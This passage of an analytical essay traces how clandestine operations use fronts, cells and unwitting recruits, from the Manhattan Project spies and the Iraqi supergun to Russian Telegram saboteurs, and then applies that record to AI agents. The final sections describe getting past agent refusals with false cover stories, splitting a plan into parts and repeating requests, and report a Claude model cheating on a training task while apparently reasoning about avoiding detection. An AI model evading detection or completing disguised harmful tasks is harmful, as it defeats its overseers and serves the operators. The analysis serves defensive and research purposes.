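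Venona supplied the first name and later helped to confirm others, but the government kept the project secret until 1995, so prosecutors could not use it in court and had to rely on confessions. The codebreakers had also identified Theodore Hall, but he had used different couriers, so Gold could not describe him, and he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. Without a confession to use as evidence, prosecutors never charged him.

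Sharing a courier raises the risk to each source. Suppose, for illustration, that each source has a 5 percent chance of being caught, and that every capture leads to the courier and from him to everyone he serves. A source with his own courier faces a 5 percent risk. If the operator saves four couriers by having one serve five sources, each source's risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, which is more than four times as high.

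Clandestine networks generally face a trade-off between secrecy and coordination. Cells with no contact cannot expose one another, but they also cannot pass on results, share a scarce radio operator or repair a broken link. Every connection that lets them do so gives an investigator a route from one cell to the next. A similar problem arises with AI agents. Splitting a task can reduce refusals but can also cause the work to fail, and researchers have measured the rates of both refusal and failure.

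### The Iraqi supergun

In the late 1980s Iraq was trying to build an enormous gun designed by Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer whose Space Research Corporation had its offices in Brussels. According to the Federation of American Scientists, factories in England, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland made the parts separately. The barrel came from two British steel firms, Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters.

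The cover story was that the barrel sections were pipes for a petrochemical plant. Iraq really was building one, under the project number PC2, and the orders for the gun carried the same number, as Trade Secretary Peter Lilley told Parliament in December 1990 (Hansard 1990). Anyone who checked the number would have found a real project, just as anyone who checked the Rabb foundation would have found a real charity.

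The story did not fully convince the people who had to make the tubes. Steelmakers need exact dimensions and tolerances, which limit what a pipe can plausibly be for. *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker* (US Embassy, London), declassified in 1993, reports claims by Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative member of parliament, that British companies had worried that the specifications did not match the stated use. Miller had taken these worries to the government on Walter Somers's behalf in 1988. He later told Parliament that he had offered three courses: the firm could withdraw, complete the order so that the authorities could trace it, or carry on (Hansard, 1990). He repeated the offer a year after first making it.

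Officials therefore had a warning two years before the seizure. A public inquiry led by the judge Sir Richard Scott, which reported in 1996, examined what they did with it. Extracts in The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) include a Security Service note of July 1988 about SRC asking a firm for two steel tubes. The firm was suspicious partly because SRC would not name the customer. According to the note, a scientific officer at the Ministry of Defence thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels.

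Ministers later gave a milder version. Hansard (1991) records Alan Clark telling Parliament that two telephone calls with Walter Somers in June 1988 had established that the tubes were "almost certainly pressure vessels of some kind". The ministry then told the trade department that it could find no military application, according to another minister's answer in Hansard (1992). These answers are hard to reconcile with the note. Scott did not settle what the ministry had believed in June 1988, but found clear evidence that before October 1989 officials had reason to suspect the tubes were for artillery.

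The trade department also received an enquiry from Sheffield Forgemasters in July 1988 about tubes for making polyethylene in Iraq. John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990) shows that only that department dealt with it, whereas the Ministry of Defence had also been involved with Walter Somers. Walter Somers reported that somebody had approached it about aiming equipment. Officials told the firm that they would not license such equipment and then, in Lilley's words, took no further action "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders".

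Scott explained why nobody had made the connection. The trade department had kept no record of what Miller and the firm told it or of the advice it gave in return, so its licensing staff could not link the two companies' orders. The departments and the Security Service had a system for exchanging such information but did not use it. In December 1989 the Secret Intelligence Service told senior readers in Whitehall that Iraq was developing a very long-range gun, but its summary did not mention British companies. The trade department had the suppliers' drawings but did not know about the gun.

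Bull had divided the order among firms, but it helped him at least as much that the British government had divided its own knowledge. Scott wrote that muddle had played a part but that "it went further than mere muddle".

Customs officers stopped eight tubes at Teesport on 10 April 1990, less than three weeks after a gunman had killed Bull in Brussels. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun* reports that the tubes were labelled as oil pipes and would have formed a 180-foot barrel. Ministry of Defence experts could now examine the tubes together, along with the firms' papers, and concluded that they belonged to a gun. Customs seems to have acted on a tip. The Federation of American Scientists calls it anonymous, while opposition members of parliament attributed it to Israeli intelligence, which the government would not confirm. The opposition members also said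 that 44 tubes had already left for Iraq.

Nicholas Ridley, then the trade secretary, told Parliament eight days later that the government had "recently" learned of the project. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) reports Scott's finding that officials had chosen the word deliberately and that it was likely to mislead. This suggests that ministers had their own reasons to seem unwitting.

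Sheffield Forgemasters insisted after the seizure that it had made petrochemical pipes with written official approval, the Roanoke Times reported. Walter Somers has better evidence of good faith, because it raised its doubts before it had to defend itself. Customs still wanted to prosecute the firm's managing director and a former SRC employee, but its barrister advised that a jury was unlikely to convict them because of the 1988 warnings, The Herald reported from the inquiry. Customs dropped the charges in November 1990. The Greek authorities had stopped Paul Ashwell, a lorry driver, with another part of the gun. He spent time in custody on a charge of importing a gun, though a British minister said he did not believe Ashwell had knowingly done anything wrong.

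### How many people can keep a secret

The leak formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, says nothing about time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, adds it. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

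L(t) = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. The National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, with 30,000 people and six years, gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, about four in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure from 6,700 people and 25 years. Misleading forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives a p about sixty times higher, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

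Take 1,000 witting people, the lowest p and ten years. Then φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.0041, and L = 1 − e^(−0.041), or 4 percent. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in ten years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 89% |

The risk of exposure rises with N, which counts only people who understand the secret, so an operator would want to keep people unwitting. Most of the 20,000 workers at Y-12 would not count towards N. The model is of little use for judging any real operation, because its result for 1,000 people ranges from "probably safe" to "almost certainly exposed" depending on which scandal is used to estimate p.

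The original formula was also wrong for groups whose size changes over time, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk year by year. For a group of constant size, as in the table, the two formulas give the same result. Grimes said that his conclusions stood. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* answered that if such a large error made no difference, Grimes had tested the model on too narrow a range of cases. In the corrected formula, φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so even a million people would have a 37 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year. This oddity hardly matters for small groups.

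Hagen (2022) makes more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* All three scandals came out, and nobody can count the secrets that never did, so p may be too high. Grimes also counted everyone in each workforce as knowing the secret, which makes p too low. He did this deliberately, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people at the NSA had known, p would be a hundred times higher, and ten people would face a 4 percent risk of exposure over ten years instead of 0.04 percent. No one knows which of the two errors is larger.

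Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's argument that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported forensic fraud at the FBI that he had taken no part in. Hagen accepts that they were at least insiders, but in that case the relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, which may have little to do with the size of the staff or the number of people in on the secret.

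A secret project can also succeed even if it is later exposed, because many secrets only have to last until the work is done. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the American public until the government announced the bomb in August 1945. By then Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all told the Soviet Union about it, but a model of public exposure would not include those leaks.

Grimes's model also assumes that any single leak brings down the whole operation, which cells are meant to prevent. It leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as codebreakers and customs officers, and the connections between members. When Harry Gold agreed to visit Albuquerque, the number of people who knew the secret stayed the same, but anyone who caught Fuchs now had a way to reach Greenglass through him.

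## Recruits found online, 2014–2026

In 1945 Harry Gold had to travel to Albuquerque to collect sketches from David Greenglass. An operator who works online can find a stranger, give him a task and pay him without entering his country. If the police catch the recruit, he may be able to give them only the name of an account. Since 2022 Russia has found so many saboteurs in Europe this way that Western officials call them "disposable". The best-documented early case involved political rallies in the United States.

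### Rallies run from St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff ran false American accounts on social media. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Wagner Group of mercenaries, funded the company. In his 2019 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, the special counsel Robert Mueller described how the staff organised rallies that they could not attend. They used one of their accounts to announce the event and message its followers. They then picked an American coordinator from those who showed interest, saying that they themselves had another commitment or were elsewhere in the country. They referred reporters to the coordinator and posted pictures after the event.

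The earliest rally Mueller traced to the company took place in November 2015, and dozens followed. Some drew hundreds of people and others almost nobody. According to the indictment American prosecutors obtained in February 2018, the staff also paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed lorry for a rally in Florida, and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. In May 2016 they got somebody to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing the "boss" a happy 55th birthday, a few days before Prigozhin turned 55.

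The coordinators knew what they were organising and presumably agreed with it. They were wrong only about who had suggested it, as many writers in the Congress for Cultural Freedom had been. Prosecutors charged none of the coordinators. Richard Pinedo, a Californian who sold bank account numbers online, went to prison after pleading guilty to identity fraud. Some of his customers were Russians who needed the numbers to open payment accounts under false names. He apparently did not know who they were, but the offence did not require him to know.

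Reporters had described the company's work by 2015, and platform records then connected it to particular accounts. The rallies did not expose it. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had bought about 3,000 advertisements for roughly $100,000. That month, according to the indictment, an employee wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she was busy covering the tracks.

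### A prank in Kuala Lumpur and a delivery in Siberia

Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, attacked Kim Jong-nam at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. Their recruiters met them in person rather than online, but the case is the clearest modern example of a cover story that disguised the act itself. By the women's account, men posing as makers of prank videos hired them separately and paid Aisyah about $100 a time to smear harmless liquids on strangers in hotels, shopping centres and airports. After several rehearsals, the real attack would have looked to them like another prank.

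Airport cameras recorded the attack, and police arrested both women within three days. Prosecutors argued that the women had known the liquid was poisonous, since the footage showed them hurrying off to wash their hands. The defence pointed out that Huong returned to the airport two days later, which she would have been unlikely to do if she had knowingly killed someone. In August 2018 a judge ruled that both had a case to answer. But in March 2019 the prosecution dropped the charge against Aisyah, and in April Huong pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means. No court decided what the women had known. Four North Korean suspects had flown out on the day of the attack, so the footage helped police catch only the two women, whom the operators had been willing to lose.

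The drivers in Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025 may have known even less. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, and lorries carried the cabins close to Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukrainian officials said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about half as many aircraft were hit.

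Russian news channels with police sources reported that the drivers had taken an ordinary order to deliver prefabricated houses, and that someone had told them by phone where to stop. A driver in Russian custody would have good reason to say this even if it were false. Better evidence comes from President Volodymyr Zelensky, who said that Ukraine had withdrawn its helpers from Russia before the attack, whereas the drivers were still with their lorries when it began. Like Paul Ashwell, who drove part of the Iraqi supergun, they could only have learned what they were carrying by taking the load apart.

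Nobody exposed this operation before the drones took off, and Ukraine had little use for secrecy after that. Russian media soon traced the lorries to a businessman who had reportedly left the country.

### Why Russia began to use disposable recruits

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, links the rise of disposable recruits to these expulsions. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, turned to former Wagner recruiters who had signed up men in poor Russian regions for the war and already knew how to advertise dangerous work to people who needed money.

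Western officials call these recruits disposable because they have no special training and the operator can easily replace one who fails, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Intelligence Uses Former Wagner Group Recruiters for Sabotage in Europe*. A recruit can be disposable without being unwitting, since he may know that he is working for Russia even though Russia will make no effort to protect him.

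Much of the recruiting takes place on Telegram, a messaging service where anyone can run a public channel and talk privately to people who reply. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* describes posts on a channel called Grey Zone that invited readers to contact an account named "Privet Bot" ("privet" is Russian for "hello"). One post showed footage of supposed sabotage in Romania that never happened. Infobae's *Adolescentes* (2026), which draws on interviews with police and agencies in six countries, reports that recruiters also look for teenagers on social media and in video games. Players are used to talking to strangers through a game's own chat or on Discord, a service that hosts chat groups.

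An advertisement removes most of the work in the recruitment cycle. Candidates come forward themselves, so the officer no longer has to spot them, and assessment mostly consists of setting a small task and seeing who does it. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) quotes Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, who says that recruiters offer well-paid work to people in personal difficulties or known criminals, and give them something simple first. *Russia's "Eyes and Ears"—and Hands*, published by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with government links, describes an anonymous recruiter who asks for photographs of NATO bases and then tries to get more. The case officers Burkett describes did the same, but had to spend months with each person. Online recruiters can approach hundreds of strangers this way and lose nothing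 when most of them stop replying.

Recruits need not speak Russian or live near the target. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) emphasised Russian-speaking men with criminal records. Four European public broadcasters later investigated a network linked to attacks in Czechia, Poland, Romania and Lithuania in 2024. That network used Latin Americans, according to *De Telegram al sabotaje* (Requena, 2026). One recruiter, a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia, found at least a dozen people for work in four EU countries, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*.

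A few of the amounts recruiters promised are known from court cases and press reports. Recruits did not always receive the money.

| Task, all in 2024 | Promised pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Block car exhausts with foam in Germany and leave stickers that blamed the Greens | €100 per car | A police patrol found foam in the men's van |
| Set fire to buses in Prague | $3,000 | A court gave the recruit, a Colombian, eight years |
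| Set fire to a paint factory in Wrocław, Poland | $4,000 | Police arrested the recruit first, and a court gave him eight years |
| Set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius | €10,000 and a car | A court gave the recruit, a teenager, three years and four months |

These sums are small for crimes that carry years in prison, which suggests that the recruits misjudged the risk. Recruiters often pay in cryptocurrency. In The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, said that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while legal cooperation across borders is slow. She also said that a failed attack can still serve Russia by frightening people and using up police time.

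An operator who uses cheap recruits can accept a higher risk that each one will fail. If ten recruits each had a one-in-five chance of success, for example, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An officer who has spent two years developing a single source could not tolerate a four-in-five chance of losing him. In practice the results are not quite independent, because one recruit's phone may lead the police to the recruiter behind the others. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* recounts how European services gradually mapped the wider Wagner network after it had enlisted a group of Britons in late 2023. Officials in those services thought that using Wagner's intermediaries had made Russia's operations less competent and less secret.

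According to Sahuquillo, the research groups Globsec and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) counted 151 known operations in Europe linked to Russia from February 2022 to February 2026. Of the 172 people involved, 95 percent had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 of those incidents to an earlier count, though some were old attacks that the researchers had only just identified. The 95 percent figure covers only people whom investigators identified. Any professionals who left no trace are missing from it, so the true share of amateurs is probably somewhat lower.

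### What the recruits knew

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of men drove to an industrial estate in east London and set fire to a warehouse. One of the units held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. The men filmed the fire, and the video reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who had contacted Wagner through Telegram and arranged for others to carry out the arson. Sahuquillo writes that, according to the British investigation, the men who lit the fire did not know they were working for Russia.

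Earl was witting, because he knew the sponsor and understood why it wanted the warehouse burned. The men in the car knew they were committing arson but were wrong about who wanted it done. Earl was their cut-out, though he could not have named anyone in Russia either, because his own contact was the Privet Bot account. Messages shown at the trial revealed that whoever ran the account scolded him for starting the fire without approval and said they could not now pay for it.

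British courts treated the two levels differently. Earl pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to an offence under the National Security Act 2023, and was sentenced to 17 years in prison. In July 2025 a jury convicted three of the others of aggravated arson alone, and acquitted a fourth man who had denied knowing about the plan. The fire-setters avoided a national security charge because they did not know the sponsor, but they still faced prison. However, the Act also covers people who "ought reasonably to know", from the other things they know, that they are acting for a foreign power. Someone like Walter Laqueur, who said that he had not tried very hard to find out, would be in a weaker position under this law than he was in 1967.

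The evidence in London was ordinary: camera footage of the car, the men's own video and the messages on Earl's phone. An operator who cannot visit the scene has to ask for proof that the recruit did the job, and the recruit usually sends it from a phone that the police can seize. Gold's superiors did not have this weakness of remote recruitment, because he could report in person.

It is harder to say how typical the London fire-setters were. Pad'ourek speaks of people whom Russia recruits "blindly", and Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), on the broadcasters' investigation, reports that recruits receive single tasks and often don't fully know whom they are working for. But anyone whom an anonymous account pays to burn a depot full of aid for Ukraine could make a good guess at who was behind it. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) argues that disposable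 recruits work for money, not out of ideology. If so, many may not have cared who the sponsor was.

Few recruits would knowingly accept a task that was likely to kill them, so the operator has to lie about it. In 2025 The Guardian reported that a 19-year-old Ukrainian had accepted $1,000 on Telegram to spray paint on a police station in Rivne. When he opened the bag he had collected for the job, he found a bomb with a phone attached and alerted the police. A month later, in March 2025, a bomb killed one teenager and maimed another in Ivano-Frankivsk. Ukrainian authorities said the boys' Russian handlers had set it off remotely while the boys were carrying it.

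The incendiary parcels sent through the courier company DHL in July 2024 worked on the same principle, except that the unwitting contributors were mostly DHL staff. Parcels from Vilnius caught fire in Leipzig, in Birmingham and near Warsaw. Another failed to ignite, which left investigators an intact device to examine. Requena reports that Germany has since attributed another Leipzig attack to Russia, a failed attack on the airport in the summer of 2026.

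Inside Ukraine the deception can go further. In December 2024 the SBU said that Russian intelligence had set "quest games" for 15- and 16-year-olds in Kharkiv. The players received coordinates, went there, and sent back photographs and a description, which Russia used to aim air strikes. The SBU has also said that Russia recruited more than 800 Ukrainians in two years, about 240 of them minors. Both claims come from the intelligence service of a country at war, which has an interest in warning parents as strongly as possible. The total also includes both children who thought they were playing a game and adults who knew they were planting a bomb.

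### The research centre behind "Dark Clark"

Prigozhin died in 2023, but parts of his influence business survived. One was the Politology network, which INPACT's *Breached* (2026) calls the historical influence branch of Wagner. *Breached* describes 74 leaked documents that showed how others had taken over the network. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, reportedly now controls it.

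In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, closed accounts belonging to an operation that may have come from the same network. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", an invented person. The operators appear to have used this persona to control the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region.

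The Center employed real people in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith. Much of what the Center published seems to have been their own original work. Their position resembled that of the scientists whom the CIA funded through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. An employee who became suspicious could have named only Mia Clark, who did not exist. She could also have learned little about the operation from her own work, because the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and research on Indian migrants has little to do with that. The studies probably mattered because they made the Center look real.

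The operators did their more aggressive work elsewhere. Lautman reports that they impersonated officials, placed invented stories in real news outlets, and tricked schools into holding events that could be used as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

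According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their work for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material. In one report, they claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address that seemed to belong to a regional education authority.

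This was convenient for the operators and also a serious mistake. An employee in Latin America saw only her own research project, and a headteacher saw only one invitation. But the program that drafted the reports received a summary of what everyone had done and why, and the company that ran the program could read that summary. The CIA's fronts had a similar problem with tax forms, which also brought together information the operators had kept separate.

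People whose jobs depend on results have reason to exaggerate them in reports to a superior, so the fact-checks and denials are better evidence of the operation's effect than the operators' own claims. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation has spread. It had not disrupted any operation at that level before.

At the same time, OpenAI closed an Iranian operation that had used seven invented journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. The editors contributed unwittingly, treating the articles as they normally treat competent freelance work. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both operations "closely resembled complex influence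 operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### Scholars whom nobody asked

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published six weeks before the Dark Clark report, describes a front that operated without most of the usual employees. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" and had a street address in Israel and a website registered in February 2025. The site listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries.

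OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong name. For example, the site attributed a study of migration policy to an Australian professor of food chemistry and used her real photograph. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the Institute listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American research organisation where she works. None had heard of the Institute. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, denied being a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also reported the use of real researchers' names.

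These scholars barely count as unwitting contributors. The Institute used their reputations, but they took no job, answered no message and did nothing for it. Using their names costs even less than hiring and deceiving an employee, who might also become suspicious at work. But the lie is easy to check, since anyone can write to a listed scholar and ask, whereas an employee of the Social Research Center would have sincerely confirmed that she worked there.

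OpenAI found online traces of a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the Institute at conferences and when submitting articles. It could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia, so they may have been witting, unwitting or something in between. The Institute disputed the press coverage in a statement that named no one.

The operators used ChatGPT for only a small part of the operation, mostly posts and comments that promoted the website, and they told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI began with these posts and followed them to the site. Brandt thinks AI let the operators avoid the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. That is true of the posts, but articles on the website, which OpenAI's models had not written, still contained such mistakes. One called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" of parties the "Svetofor coalition",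 using the Russian word for traffic light.

OpenAI passed its findings to Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Most of the operation's posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

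## What the human record predicts, and how an AI agent differs from a recruit

The history of fronts, cells and online recruits over the past eighty years gives some basis for predicting what will happen when an operator uses AI agents instead of people. Almost any outcome can be made to fit a historical pattern afterwards, so each prediction should include a result that would count against it.

1. An agent helps more often when the operator gives a plausible false purpose than when he asks openly. Nearly everyone refuses a cold pitch from an intelligence officer, but a West German interpreter passed on secrets because she thought they were going to Denmark. If agents refuse a harmful request as often with a cover story as without one, the prediction is wrong.
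2. Splitting a plan lowers refusals but adds failures of execution. The soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos worked much faster once they knew what the numbers were for. Split plans that meet as many refusals as whole ones, or that work just as reliably, would count against this.
3. Checks on single tasks miss most schemes, and joined records catch more. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, credits his capture to a financial investigation, reports from sources and an inquiry across agencies. The prediction fails if checks on one task at a time catch as many schemes as joined records do, for the same number of false alarms.
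4. Exposure comes mainly where the parts meet. Harry Gold led the FBI from Klaus Fuchs to David Greenglass, and misfiled tax forms connected the CIA's dummy foundations to real ones. The contrary evidence would be a run of cases in which one task gave the operation away and no shared account, file, payment or go-between played a part.
5. Operators favour replaceable workers and borrowed identities. Russian recruiters hired strangers on Telegram, and the International Burke Institute listed scholars who had never heard of it. Operators who mostly built up a few long-lived accounts in their own names would contradict this.
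6. Some workers notice that a task does not fit its cover story, which helps only if they can report it. The teenager in Rivne who found a bomb in his bag could call the police. The prediction is wrong if agents never remark on such a mismatch, or if their remarks stop schemes even when nobody receives them.
7. Wider suspicion falls mostly on innocent people. Every day people in every city drop paper cups, Mulligan points out, and nearly all of them are litterers, though occasionally one is a case officer leaving something for a source. A broad check whose alarms were mostly right would refute this.

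The last prediction follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an operator, and that a check flags 90 percent of operators and 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 operators and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an operator. Because a security service can't investigate every dropped cup, Mulligan's remedy is to narrow the search to cups dropped by suspected intelligence officers.

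The two halves of the second prediction have opposite effects on an operator's chance of success, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent refuses a whole plan 80 percent of the time and otherwise completes it 90 percent of the time, which gives the operator an 18 percent chance of success. He then divides the plan into ten parts. If the agent refuses each part 2 percent of the time and completes 95 percent of those it accepts, his chance rises to (0.98 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 49 percent. With 25 such parts it would fall to 17 percent, slightly worse than asking for the whole plan. Measuring refusals alone could therefore make splitting look much more useful than it is.

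The fourth and fifth predictions are the hardest to test fairly, because they rest on operations that somebody discovered. Links between parts may dominate the record only because investigators know how to follow them. The record also contains exceptions, such as Michael Wood, who learned the student association's secret from its president over lunch and took it to a magazine.

### Where an agent is unlike a recruit

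Several differences between people and agents could upset these predictions, and they don't all favour the same side.

| | Human recruit | AI agent | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Remembers earlier jobs | Starts each session afresh unless software supplies notes | Operator |
| Reward | Usually wants money or something else | Needs no pay, only an account or a computer to run on | Operator |
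| Doubt | May grow suspicious or frightened over months | Builds up none from one session to the next | Operator |
| Repeated requests | May go to the police after the first one | Can receive the same request many times | Operator |
| Records | Can tell investigators what he remembers | The provider may see every part and keep logs | Defender |
| Correction | Needs a warning of his own | The provider can retrain all the copies it runs at once | Defender |
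| Inspection | Has thoughts that nobody can examine directly | Researchers can pause it, copy it and partly read its internal activity | Defender |

The ability to repeat a request may be the difference that matters most to an operator. Michael Rochford puts the refusal rate for cold pitches at 99.9 percent. If an agent refused a request at that rate and every attempt were independent, a thousand attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one acceptance. No case officer could approach a thousand people, since any of them might report him. But attempts on an agent are not really independent, because every copy has had the same training and the same wording tends to get the same answer. Each failed attempt may also leave a record with the provider.

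Because copies of a model are the same, a story that works on one will probably work on the others, whereas a story that convinces one human recruit may fail with the next. The sameness can also help defenders, because if the provider notices and retrains the model, the story may stop working everywhere. However, retraining does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

Forgetting is a disadvantage for the operator too, because long jobs need continuity. An operator who saves notes to provide it creates a file that describes the operation. The notes also give the agent more material in later sessions from which to infer that a task does not fit its stated purpose. The operator benefits more clearly from not having to pay the agent, since payments to recruits have helped police in Europe. However, he may still have to pay the provider, and that payment can identify him.

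### The case for running an agent like a source

In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former intelligence officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears advise organisations to treat an AI system as a human source whose reports need checking. In their experience, the most dangerous source is the one who convincingly tells an officer what he wants to hear, and they see the same fault in models trained to please their users. They recommend recording each question, the system's answer and what later proved true. They would treat a retrained model as a new source, because its earlier reliability may not carry over.

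They say they are not AI experts, and their advice is meant to help honest users get accurate answers from models that may flatter them, which is a different problem from users deceiving a model. But one recommendation also bears on misuse. They tell users to divide a problem into separate, well-defined questions because the answers are easier to verify. If splitting tasks is good practice for honest customers, a provider can't treat it as a sign of bad intent.

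Graves, who chairs the department of intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, an American military college, makes a stronger argument, which depends on the agent's position and not on human motives. Once an intelligence agency gives an AI system sensitive access and some discretion, the system is in the position of a trusted employee, and its owners cannot easily tell whether it uses that access as they intended. Graves accepts that agents do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the familiar motives in espionage cases. The problem they share with human insiders is that an insider who understands the checks can pass them. Robert Hanssen spied on the FBI from inside its counterintelligence work for more than two decades, and routine monitoring did not catch him.

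Agents may also pass checks in this way. Graves describes a method from Anthropic that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one case, a Claude model cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was working out how to avoid detection. A review of its output might well have missed this. Human counterintelligence has no comparable method, so Graves concludes that an institution that can inspect an agent like this will find it hard to justify not doing so.

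In *The Authority Gap*, published in Security Management, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace industry, calls an approved agent that follows planted instructions a "double agent" and recommends treating agents as staff whom an adversary might recruit. The label is misleading because a double agent knows he has changed sides, whereas an agent following planted instructions is more like a clerk acting on a forged order. Removing the document that contains the instructions normally restores the agent's usual behavior in the next session. Tidwell's remedies depend less on loyalty than his vocabulary suggests. He wants an agent's authority to vary with what it is doing and why, so that a human supervisor decides on unusual requests.

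Other practitioners doubt that the human record helps. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The most consistent finding was doubt about applying frameworks for human adversaries directly to machines. One open-source investigator called the analogy "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts can use budgets, laws and decades of political history to guess what a newly discovered Russian hacking group wants, but an AI system that has escaped its owners has no such background.

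This objection is much weaker when a person is misusing the agent. The operator still has a target, a budget and perhaps a government behind him, so analysts can study him in the usual way. Bollinger and colleagues concede something similar about AI systems that go wrong inside an institution, where investigators have plenty of context from the system's assigned task and its place in the organisation. Another of their interviewees thought the analogy worth keeping if analysts state which of its assumptions they keep and which they leave out.

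### The confused deputy

The rival view starts with a 1970s incident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the program permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive extra output from the compiler, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

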